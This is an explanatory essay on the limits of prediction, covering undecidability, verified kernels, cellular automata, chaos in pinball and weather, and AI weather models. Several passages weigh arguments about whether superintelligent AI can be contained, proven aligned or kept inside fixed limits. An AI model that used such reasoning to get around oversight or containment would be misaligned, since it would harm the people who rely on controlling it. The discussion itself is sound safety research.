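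Limited memory also makes the halting problem decidable, in theory. A closed machine with *s* bits of memory has roughly 2<sup>*s*</sup> possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But fifty bytes of memory allow about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup> states, more than the 10<sup>120</sup> operations that Lloyd estimated for the whole universe. To find out whether such a machine stops, an agent may have to understand the program instead of waiting for it to repeat a state.

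The last row of the table is about how often a checker is right. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) considers machines that read and write symbols on a tape with a left-hand end but no right-hand end, running a program picked at random from all those with *n* internal states. For large *n*, about 13.5% of the programs (1/*e*²) contain no instruction that leads to stopping, so a checker can immediately identify them as programs that never stop. A much larger group move the reading head off the left-hand end of the tape. Until a random program repeats a state, each step is as likely to move the head left as right, so the share of programs whose head falls off before any state repeats approaches 100% as *n* grows. A checker can quickly identify these programs too.

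This refutes the claim that approximate prediction is impossible for every kind of program, but the result is of limited use. The method depends on the machine being able to run off the end of its tape, so the proof doesn't apply to a tape that is infinite in both directions. The method also works because nearly all random programs crash before they do anything interesting, and the programs people care about are not random.

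In other languages the share of hard cases does not approach zero as programs get longer. Suppose a language treats any string of bits as a program and lets a working program ignore whatever follows it. A programmer could write a version of Contrary that runs the checker on its whole text, including the ignored part. If the working part takes *k* bits, one in every 2<sup>*k*</sup> longer strings is a copy of Contrary with different padding, and the checker fails on all of them. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set *almost decidable* if its undecidable part can be confined to a share of cases that tends to zero. Some machines that can run every program have an almost decidable halting problem, and others do not. For those that do not, the padding argument only shows that the error rate stays above zero. With *k* = 1,000, the share it guarantees is about one in 10<sup>301</sup>.

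### Choosing a program that someone can prove things about

An engineer can design a program so that she can prove what it will do, and reject any design for which she can't find a proof. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but doesn't prevent anyone from settling a particular case.

A well-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to a computer's memory and processor). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always do what a precise specification requires. C can express any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to C programs as a class. The theorem did not prevent the proof, because Klein and colleagues wrote the kernel with the proof in mind. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level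 code worked correctly.

People can sometimes work out whether a program will stop even if nobody designed it to be easy to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate undecidability with *busy beavers*, simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of states. When they wrote, the record five-state machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a machine-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops. It needed several methods because no single one handled every machine. Six-state machines are far harder to analyse. One found in 2010 stops after more than 10<sup>36534</sup> steps, and some others remain unsettled because predicting them amounts to solving open problems about whole numbers.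 So a program doesn't have to be long or intelligent to be beyond anyone's present ability to predict, which is a good reason to choose programs carefully instead of hoping to be able to analyse any program that comes along.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But it points out that developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned models by combining a finite set of operations that are each provably aligned. It argues that alignment should follow from a model's architecture instead of being added afterwards, and that every model should be required to halt.

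It is easy to accept that such models exist, since a program that answers "no" to every question might qualify. It is harder to tell whether any of them would be useful. The construction also needs properties that still hold when actions are combined, and harmlessness often doesn't. For example, it may be safe to order either of two chemicals but not both.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They wrote that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, unrestricted programs and the state of the world as input, so they think the restrictions would make it useless for these problems. Landry's point about learning supports their argument, because a system that keeps learning may behave in ways its designers never examined.

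But a proof about a fixed part of a system can hold whatever the changing part does. An operating system runs programs that its designers have never seen, and later proofs showed that the seL4 kernel, if set up correctly, prevents any program from altering memory it has no permission to alter. The proof doesn't require predicting what the program will try to do. In the same way, a learning system could run behind a fixed component that limits its actions, and proving that it stays inside those limits wouldn't require predicting what it learns. Landry's step from "nobody can predict its learning" to "nobody can prove any property of it" therefore fails.

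The reply is much stronger when the property concerns people rather than memory. A memory limit can be defined exactly inside the computer, but harm to humans happens outside it. HaltHarm avoids this difficulty only because Alfonseca and colleagues gave it a single labelled instruction that does the harm. A real system might do harm through a long series of ordinary messages and purchases. To prove that it won't, someone would need a precise definition of harm and a model of how the world responds to each action, and an error in either would make the proof worthless. This is also the main difficulty for proposals to base AI safety on proof. So we may be unable to prove that an advanced learning system won't do harm, but the reason would be our limited knowledge of the world, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

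Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, repeats the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues and concludes that complete control is impossible. But she advises accepting methods with a small but nonzero error rate and spending resources on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour. Dakara, on the other side of the 2025 exchange, could have agreed with this advice, since he had claimed only that a superintelligence would miss fewer dangers than people do.

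### Computation without a shortcut

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. Stephen Wolfram called a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict what it will do using much less computation than the process itself uses. Predicting its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of computing. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argued that such processes are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to predict.

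Much of his evidence came from *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some soon produce a fixed or repeating pattern, while others produce patterns that look random for as long as anyone has run them. One of the 256, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so questions about its long-term behaviour can be undecidable.

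Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), asked whether coarse-graining could make such systems easier to predict. They went through all 256 rules with the following procedure:

1. Group the cells into blocks of *N* and work out what each block will contain after *N* steps, for every possible content of the block and its two neighbours.
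2. Give each possible block a label, using fewer labels than there are kinds of block, so that some detail disappears.
3. Check whether the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the next label of the middle one. If they do, the labels follow a simpler rule of their own, and if they don't, try other labels or another block size.

When the check succeeds, the coarse version is exact. Running the original and then labelling the blocks gives the same result as labelling the blocks first and then running the simpler rule.

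They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, or about 94%. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Solid regions therefore shrink steadily from their edges, so an observer can work out in advance how long a large one will last.

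A coarse version of a rule can be as unpredictable as the original, so the 94% figure is not the share of rules that are predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld call a rule predictable only if it is reducible or has a coarse version that is, and they did not show this for all 240. Nobody had proved that rule 146 was itself irreducible. To their knowledge, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 with such a proof, and the only simple coarse version they found of it was trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting state. If each block of five cells counts as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every block is 0 from the first step onward.

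That forecast is perfectly accurate forever, but useless to nearly everyone. It would be all someone needed to know, though, if 01010 were the disaster they feared. Safety questions often have this form, since they ask whether a certain kind of state will ever occur rather than what will happen in detail. A coarse description can answer such a question only if it correctly predicts the outcome people care about. The experiment offers less help here, because Israeli and Goldenfeld tried many labels and kept the ones that worked, while someone worried about a flood has to start with the label "flood".

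A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that the chance of finding some coarse version approaches 100% as the blocks get larger, because large-scale rules tend to be simple. Larger blocks also discard more detail, so the versions that are easiest to find may leave out what someone wants to predict. Together the two papers show that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects, but they don't establish which respects are predictable in any real system.

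### Why a strong general predictor has to be complex

A program can predict one process well without being good at prediction in general. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short, elegant program could be a good general predictor. He considered sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate, and measured the complexity of each sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor reads the sequence one digit at a time and predicts the next. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

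No computable predictor can learn every such sequence. For any predictor, someone can write a program that runs it to find its next guess, then outputs the other digit. The predictor is then wrong every time. This program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so if the predictor takes *k* bits, the sequence that defeats it has a complexity of at most *k* + *c*, where *c* is a small constant. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n*. Legg also showed that such predictors exist and need not be much more complex than this.

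So there is no short general formula for prediction, but this doesn't limit a superintelligence much. Its program could be trillions of bits long, and a sequence built to defeat it would be about as complex as the program. Natural processes aren't built to defeat a particular predictor, although an opponent with a copy of its program might be. Legg's standard also differs from what most users need, because a predictor may take a very long time to meet it, or fail it while still being right 99% of the time.

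His second result is more relevant to safety. Using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, he proved that any consistent formal system of mathematics has a complexity threshold. For any level above that threshold, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that level, even if it can. Developers might therefore build a very powerful general predictor without being able to prove how powerful it is. They could still test it and prove other things about it, such as which parts of memory it can alter.

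### Can an agent work out how far ahead it can predict?

An agent that knew how far ahead its forecasts were reliable could avoid relying on the rest. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that in general no agent can determine this limit for itself. He considers chaotic systems, writing λ for the average rate at which small errors grow, called the Lyapunov exponent. If the agent starts with an error ε and can tolerate an error δ, he gives its prediction horizon as

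*T* = (1/λ) × ln(δ / *C*ε)

where *C* is a constant. He then argues that an agent can't compute its own horizon for arbitrary systems of this kind, because it would have to check its forecasts for every time and every starting state, which he compares to the halting problem.

The formula provides counterexamples. One is a process that starts with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, doubles it and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. An error in the starting number doubles each time, so λ = ln 2 and *C* = 1. If the agent knows the starting number to within 2<sup>−50</sup> and can tolerate an error of 1/8, or 2<sup>−3</sup>, it can work out before making any forecasts that its horizon is 47 steps.

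Ganguly's claim is about arbitrary systems, so one example doesn't refute it. But his proof is only a sketch, and its central comparison, with the halting problem, has a gap. The halting problem is hard because a program may run for ever, and no amount of waiting proves that it will. By Ganguly's own formula, though, a system with a positive λ always has a finite horizon. An agent that knew the system's exact rule and could reliably bound its own errors could find that horizon by checking each step in turn until the error became too large. To show that the horizon is uncomputable, he would need a way to turn any program into a system whose horizon would let us determine whether the program stops, and he doesn't give one.

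His argument is stronger when the system includes the agent's own reasoning, because the agent can then run into the same self-reference as Wolpert's devices. If its forecasts don't affect the system, the agent can also estimate its horizon without any proof, by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, one day ahead, two days ahead and so on, and finding where they stop being more accurate than the long-run average.

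## Chaos theory and experiments with weather models

How far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system depends on how fast errors grow in it. For a simple system, calculating this growth takes only some trigonometry. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, calculated it for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap *L* of 5 cm between any two disks. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

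### How fast errors grow in pinball

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance *b* from the disk's centre. It hits the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ, and the bounce turns it through an angle of 2θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance d*b* to one side. It hits the disk at a slightly different angle, and the two differences are related by

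d*b* = *R* cos θ dθ

After the bounce the paths are no longer parallel, because their directions differ by 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*L* dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives the new distance between them:

d*b*₁ ≥ (2*L* / *R* cos θ) d*b*₀ ≥ (2*L* / *R*) d*b*₀ = 5 d*b*₀

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. An error in the ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An atom is about 10<sup>−10</sup> m across, and 5<sup>12</sup> is about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it completely.

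This growth gives a Lyapunov exponent of ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A player who measured the starting position ten times more precisely could predict only ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 more bounces. To predict 24 bounces instead of 12, she would have to reduce the error by another factor of 244 million, to about four thousand times smaller than a proton.

AI Impacts argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from doing better than atomic precision, but this limit is too strict for a steel ball. The principle sets a minimum for the product of the errors in position and momentum. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two leaves a position error of around 10<sup>−17</sup> m. That would allow someone to predict about 22 bounces, although the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. This limit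 is ten million times finer than atomic precision, but it adds only ten bounces. A superintelligence with better cameras and a more precisely made board might predict the ball's path after eight bounces, when people no longer could, but it would soon reach the same limit.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

In pinball, a better measurement always lets you predict a little further ahead. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in some systems these gains shrink so quickly that the prediction horizon stays finite, however small the initial error. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "real" butterfly effect in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

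A turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large, and so on up to the largest. How long the error takes to reach the largest eddies depends on how the fluid's energy is divided between large and small ones. If the energy at wavenumber *k* (the number of waves that fit into a fixed distance) is proportional to *k*<sup>−*p*</sup>, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to *k*<sup>(*p*−3)/2</sup>. For ordinary three-dimensional turbulence *p* is 5/3, so halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2<sup>−2/3</sup>, or about 0.63.

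If the last step, in which the error spreads to the largest eddies, takes one unit of time, the step before it takes 0.63, the one before that takes 0.40, and so on. The table gives the total time for errors that start at different sizes.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts, compared with the largest | Time to reach the largest if *p* = 5/3 | Time if *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1 |
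| 1/4 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 2.03 | 3 |
| 1/1,024 | 2.68 | 10 |
| Ever smaller | Never more than 2.70 | No limit |

When *p* is 3, eddies of every size turn over in the same time, and each halving adds a full unit. The real atmosphere has roughly this steeper spectrum in weather systems larger than several hundred kilometres and the 5/3 spectrum in smaller ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) write in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that nobody is sure how such turbulence models relate to the real atmosphere, though most meteorologists accept that the atmosphere very likely has a limit of this kind too.

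Viscosity smooths out motion below about a millimetre, so the eddies don't get smaller for ever. Below that scale the pinball rule applies again, and every tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast. But the smallest eddies turn over so fast that each gain adds only seconds. The horizon therefore isn't strictly finite, but a storm forecaster can treat it as finite.

Physicists call the idealised version of this *spontaneous stochasticity*. As the viscosity and the random noise in a fluid both shrink towards zero, its motion stays random instead of becoming deterministic. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak and colleagues (2024) tested whether the random motion of molecules would be enough to start the process, using theoretical estimates and a shell model, a simplified set of equations that keeps only a few numbers for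 the motion at each scale. In the model, molecular noise alone made the largest eddies unpredictable within a few of their turnover times.

They also found that the probabilities of the different outcomes didn't depend on the details of the noise. A forecaster could therefore learn the right probabilities but could not predict which outcome would occur, as with radioactive decay. A shell model leaves out the geometry of the flow, so the result may not hold for the full equations of fluid motion. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) studies the idea using a method that physicists use to relate a system's behaviour at different scales.

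### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

Meteorologists often score a forecast by its *anomaly correlation*. They subtract the normal values for the date from both the forecast map and the observed map, then correlate the differences. A perfect forecast scores 1, an unrelated one scores about 0, and by convention, a forecast of large weather systems counts as useful while its score stays above 0.6. The best forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) were useful for about 7 days in the late 1980s and about 10 days when Zhang and colleagues wrote, a gain of one day per decade. Forecasts of hurricane tracks improved at almost the same rate. In the Atlantic, the average error of a five-day track forecast in 2016 was smaller than that of a two-day forecast in 1990.

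Computing power grew exponentially over the same period. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) suggest that the gain was steady because exponentially more computing went into a problem that gets exponentially harder. The pinball calculation implies the same steady gain if each decade of progress reduces the initial error by a similar factor.

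Zhang and colleagues tested how much further ahead the weather could be forecast. They ran ECMWF's 9-km model for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made two groups of ten forecasts. In one group the starting conditions differed by as much as the actual uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere, and in the other by a tenth as much. They treated the model as perfect, so any disagreement between the forecasts in a group came from the starting conditions. For one winter date they also ran a pair of forecasts with a 3-km American model.

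Even with the smaller differences, the forecasts for day 15 had almost nothing in common beyond the season. One that started on 24 December predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. Northern Europe actually had a severe cold spell, and the United States was near normal or slightly warm. Zhang and colleagues concluded that cutting the initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, but would help much less with small features such as thunderstorms. In Penn State's announcement, the lead author, Fuqing Zhang, put the limit of useful forecasts at about two weeks on average.

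The effect of one tenfold cut in initial uncertainty isn't enough to distinguish Lorenz's finite horizon from ordinary chaos, in which a second tenfold cut would add another five days. The evidence that a second cut would add less comes from how errors of different sizes grow. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) describes earlier simulations in which fast error growth from small-scale storms takes over once initial uncertainty falls to 10–20% of today's level. Most of the easy gains are therefore still to come, but they would extend forecasts only by days.

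The meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method of Zhang and colleagues (2019), partly because the models contain errors. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model error does not affect the intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a nearly perfect model. They are right about the definition, but estimating the limit requires a real model, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their estimate is only as accurate as the model used to make it.

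### AI weather models and the missing butterfly effect

Since 2022, AI models have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts. Their developers train them on about forty years of past weather, usually from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere from old observations. Most of these models forecast well without containing any equations of motion, so their behaviour might show whether Lorenz's limit is real.

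Selz and Craig tested one of them, Pangu-Weather, against ICON, a German model that solves the equations of motion. They started both on 26 June 2021 and ran them for three days, once with starting errors as large as today's and once with errors 1,000 times smaller. With today's errors the two models behaved much alike, except that Pangu's forecasts briefly drew closer together at the start. But with the smaller errors, ICON's forecasts separated extremely fast for the first three hours, then more slowly as the errors at small scales reached their maximum size, while Pangu's separated at nearly the same slow rate as they had with today's errors. After three days the energy of the differences was about 100,000 times smaller in Pangu than in ICON.

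If Pangu were right, forecasters could therefore extend the horizon as far as they liked by measuring more precisely. Selz and Craig regard this as a mistake by the model. Yet in the same experiments, Pangu forecast high-altitude winds slightly better than ICON did. Each experiment took 16 hours of processor time with Pangu and 1.3 million with ICON at its finest resolution, which limited the finest ICON runs to five forecasts.

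Selz and Craig (2026) tested several more AI models in a follow-up, *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, and found that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors did not grow faster. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise in the computation. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The test at scales of about 400 km was fair mainly to one model, NeuralGCM, because the other three started with errors at those scales that were already as large as they could get. NeuralGCM's errors started much smaller but did not grow as expected.

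Hassanzadeh and colleagues attributed the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu has four versions, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Run on its own, the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days, but the 1-hour version came much closer to reproducing the explosive growth of small errors in ICON. Shorter steps also mean more steps, each of which adds its own error, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

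For a cleaner test, they used Lorenz 96, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained networks of identical design on different parts of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on all the data. The Lyapunov exponent of these networks was about eight times smaller than that of the true system. They had learned the average effect of the fast variables without reproducing the fast growth of errors. Only the networks trained on complete or nearly complete data showed anything like the butterfly effect.

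So a predictor can forecast the large scales better by ignoring the small ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse versions of cellular automata, and for weather an approximate coarse model forecasts better in practice than a detailed one. The result also makes AI models weak evidence about the atmosphere's true limit of predictability, since their slow error growth may come from what their training data omit. But ICON is a model too, and nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same start. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a numerical one.

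### Forecasts that use hindsight

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit came from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and asked whether any starting conditions would make it forecast accurately for a month. Their method needs to know what the weather actually did:

1. Start GraphCast from the ERA5 record for a given time and run a forecast.
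2. Compare the forecast with what happened, and calculate how each number in the starting conditions affected the error.
3. Adjust the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeat many times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by a few days and continue.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The squared error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation for pressure patterns at mid-height in the atmosphere stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33.

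No one could have issued these forecasts at the time. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting conditions exist. They reason that if small-scale errors made large-scale weather unpredictable within two weeks, no starting conditions could produce a forecast that matched the real weather for so long, so those errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

However, a chaotic system is easy to fit in hindsight. The process in the previous section repeatedly doubles a number and drops any whole part. If we write "heads" when the number is below ½ and "tails" when it isn't, some starting number will reproduce any given record of 30 coin tosses, and someone who has seen the tosses can calculate it. That match is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the tosses.

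Vonich and Hakim had a harder task, because each toss uses up one binary digit of the starting number, whereas their starting conditions contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather they had to match. Their adjustments to these conditions were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere. On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, which independent balloon measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5. The method also worked on 12 dates from a separate reconstruction of past weather.

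When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu, its squared error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. If the adjustments had mainly corrected errors in the record, they should have helped Pangu nearly as much. Much of GraphCast's improvement must therefore have come from compensating for its own mistakes.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) report a further experiment that makes the result harder to interpret. For 36 dates in 2017, they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast to fit the following ten days. This reduced the error by 76%, almost the same as the 79% they got by adjusting only the starting conditions. Adjusting both reduced it by 80%, and giving the model a separate adjustment for each day reduced it by 87%. If changing the model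 works about as well as changing the starting conditions, a good fit doesn't show that the starting conditions were wrong, or that the atmosphere is predictable from the right ones.

Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu's forecasts. The improvement in GraphCast's forecasts from changing the starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the improvement in Pangu's rose from 14% to 21%. Gains shared by both models are better evidence that the record contains real errors, though both models were trained on ERA5 and may have the same faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer intrinsic limit, because they can't tell where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins.

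*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation, in which the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere and the adjusted starting conditions pick out slow, large-scale patterns that last longer. Some patterns probably do last longer. But a theorem that slow patterns can have a longer horizon doesn't show that the adjustments found them. GraphCast can fit the same weather by other means, so it remains uncertain whether they did.

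Even if the atmosphere were predictable for a month, forecasting that far ahead would take extraordinarily precise measurements. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day after the third day, so the initial conditions for a good 30-day forecast must be right to very roughly one part in 2<sup>27</sup>, or 130 million, in the directions that most affect the forecast. Vonich and Hakim found such initial conditions using data on the weather that followed. A superintelligence making a real forecast wouldn't have that data, so it would have to find them with instruments.

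### What stays predictable in a chaotic system

Chaos can make a system's exact state unpredictable while leaving its limits and long-run statistics predictable. For example, start with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Errors double at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting number to within 10<sup>−10</sup> can't predict *x* beyond about 33 steps. But *x* never goes above 1, and from almost any start it spends 20.5% of its time above 0.9 in the long run. If *x* were the height of a river, an engineer with a flood wall at 1 would not need a forecast. With the wall at 0.9, she would know how often the town would flood, but she could predict particular floods only about 33 steps ahead.

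Likewise, in the pinball game, the ball's direction becomes unpredictable after about 12 bounces, but its speed never changes because it loses no energy to friction or bounces. Many chaotic systems with friction also have an *attractor*, a limited set of states that they approach and then stay in. Forecasts of each storm's position fail within weeks, but sunlight, friction and the oceans keep the atmosphere within a range that forecasters know well.

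There is a middle range between daily weather and long-run climate. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which averages over many forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days, since averaging removes details that the forecasts disagree on. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere, because they argued that fine detail is neither predictable nor necessary beyond two weeks. The model's skill is comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

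A model that forecasts next week well can still get the long-run behaviour wrong. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year. Some became numerically unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable ones damped small-scale noise and still produced different weather from different starting conditions. We can trust a model's long-run statistics only if it stays on something like the true attractor.

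### When the statistics fail too

Heninger and Johnson describe two cases in which even the statistics of a chaotic system become unpredictable. The first is a *non-stationary* system, whose statistics change over time in ways nobody can foresee. If the multiplier in the equation above is 3.80 instead of 4, *x* still jumps about without any visible pattern. But if it is 3.83, less than 1% higher, *x* soon settles into repeating three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. If the multiplier drifted unpredictably, a long record of past behaviour could be a very poor guide to what came next.

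Drift is easier to handle when its cause is known. Climate scientists expect greenhouse gases to change the statistics of the weather, and they can forecast the change for a given path of emissions. But that path depends on what people do. A forecaster who relies only on past weather may also miss events that have never happened before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models. This is a serious weakness for safety because the disasters that matter most may have no precedent.

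A *multistable* system can settle into different kinds of lasting behaviour depending on where it starts. For example, a planet might stay either mostly covered in ice or mostly free of it with the same amount of sunlight. Each state has its own predictable climate, but a forecaster has to know which state the planet will end up in.

If a smooth boundary separates the starting states that lead to each of two outcomes, the outcome is uncertain only for states very close to it. In some chaotic systems the boundary is a fractal, with detail at every scale. Celso Grebogi and colleagues showed in 1983 that the share of starting states whose outcome is uncertain is then proportional to ε<sup>α</sup>, where ε is the measurement error and α can be much less than 1. If α is 0.1, measuring ten times more precisely reduces that share by only about 21%, and halving it requires measuring 1,024 times more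 precisely. A superintelligence could know both possible futures of such a system in detail and still be unable to predict which would occur.

Landry's question about human extinction might resemble either the river that can never rise above 1 or the planet with two possible climates. Chaos theory does not settle which, because the answer depends on the machines and their surroundings.

### Whether chaos puts a ceiling on superintelligence

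Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. They imagine one with as much computing power and memory as physics allows. It could still have little advantage over people at a task, either because people already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because the task is so hard that nothing can do it well. They put many predictions about chaotic systems in the second group. Measurements, theories and calculations all contain errors, which chaos amplifies until the forecast is useless, and more intelligence can delay this only slightly. Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence is much less useful in chaotic systems, because plans depend on predictions.

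They accept that a superintelligence might still be better than people at predicting the statistics of chaotic systems and might find patterns that people have missed. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate.

The pinball and weather results support the central point of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. There is almost certainly a low limit on how accurately any agent could predict the exact path of a pinball, or the weather in a particular town three months ahead. The dispute is over how much this limits an agent that can choose which predictions to rely on. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that it merges the question of whether a superintelligence would know everything with the question of whether it could greatly outperform people. He imagined an AI equivalent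 to ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each working at 100 times human speed. It couldn't forecast next year's storms, but it would clearly have an advantage over humanity.

Others on LessWrong have replied that the argument would also rule out things people have already done. If plans need predictions, and chaotic systems are unpredictable and everywhere, then it seems that no agent can plan very far. Yet people have travelled to the Moon and live through the winter in Antarctica, because they found parts of the world that are regular enough to rely on. A superintelligence would be limited to little more than this only if people had already found nearly all of those regularities, and nobody has shown that they have.

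This reply refutes the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level, but not the narrower claim that some tasks have low ceilings, which is the only one Heninger and Johnson say they can prove. It also doesn't show that many useful regularities remain undiscovered, though weather research gives some reason to think so. Meteorologists have studied the atmosphere intensively for decades, yet training AI models still turned up new ways to forecast it as well as the best physics-based models do, with a tiny fraction of the computing. But AI models have not yet extended genuine forecasts of daily weather far past ten days.

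Professional pinball players show how both sides can be right. As AI Impacts describes, they catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where the ball moves chaotically, such as among the disks. They score far more points than beginners, even though they can't predict the ball's path through the disks any better.

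## Data on how predictable people and societies are

Nobody can calculate a person's future from equations of motion, so researchers study how predictable people are by making forecasts and comparing them with what happened. One of the largest tests used the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, an unusually high share of them to unmarried parents.

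### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 the study's data on the children at age 15 were not yet available to outsiders. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe a contest they ran before releasing the data. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The variables came from psychological tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children. Contestants also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the others. The contest drew valid entries from 160 teams.

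Salganik and colleagues scored the entries with a measure called *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of always predicting the average)

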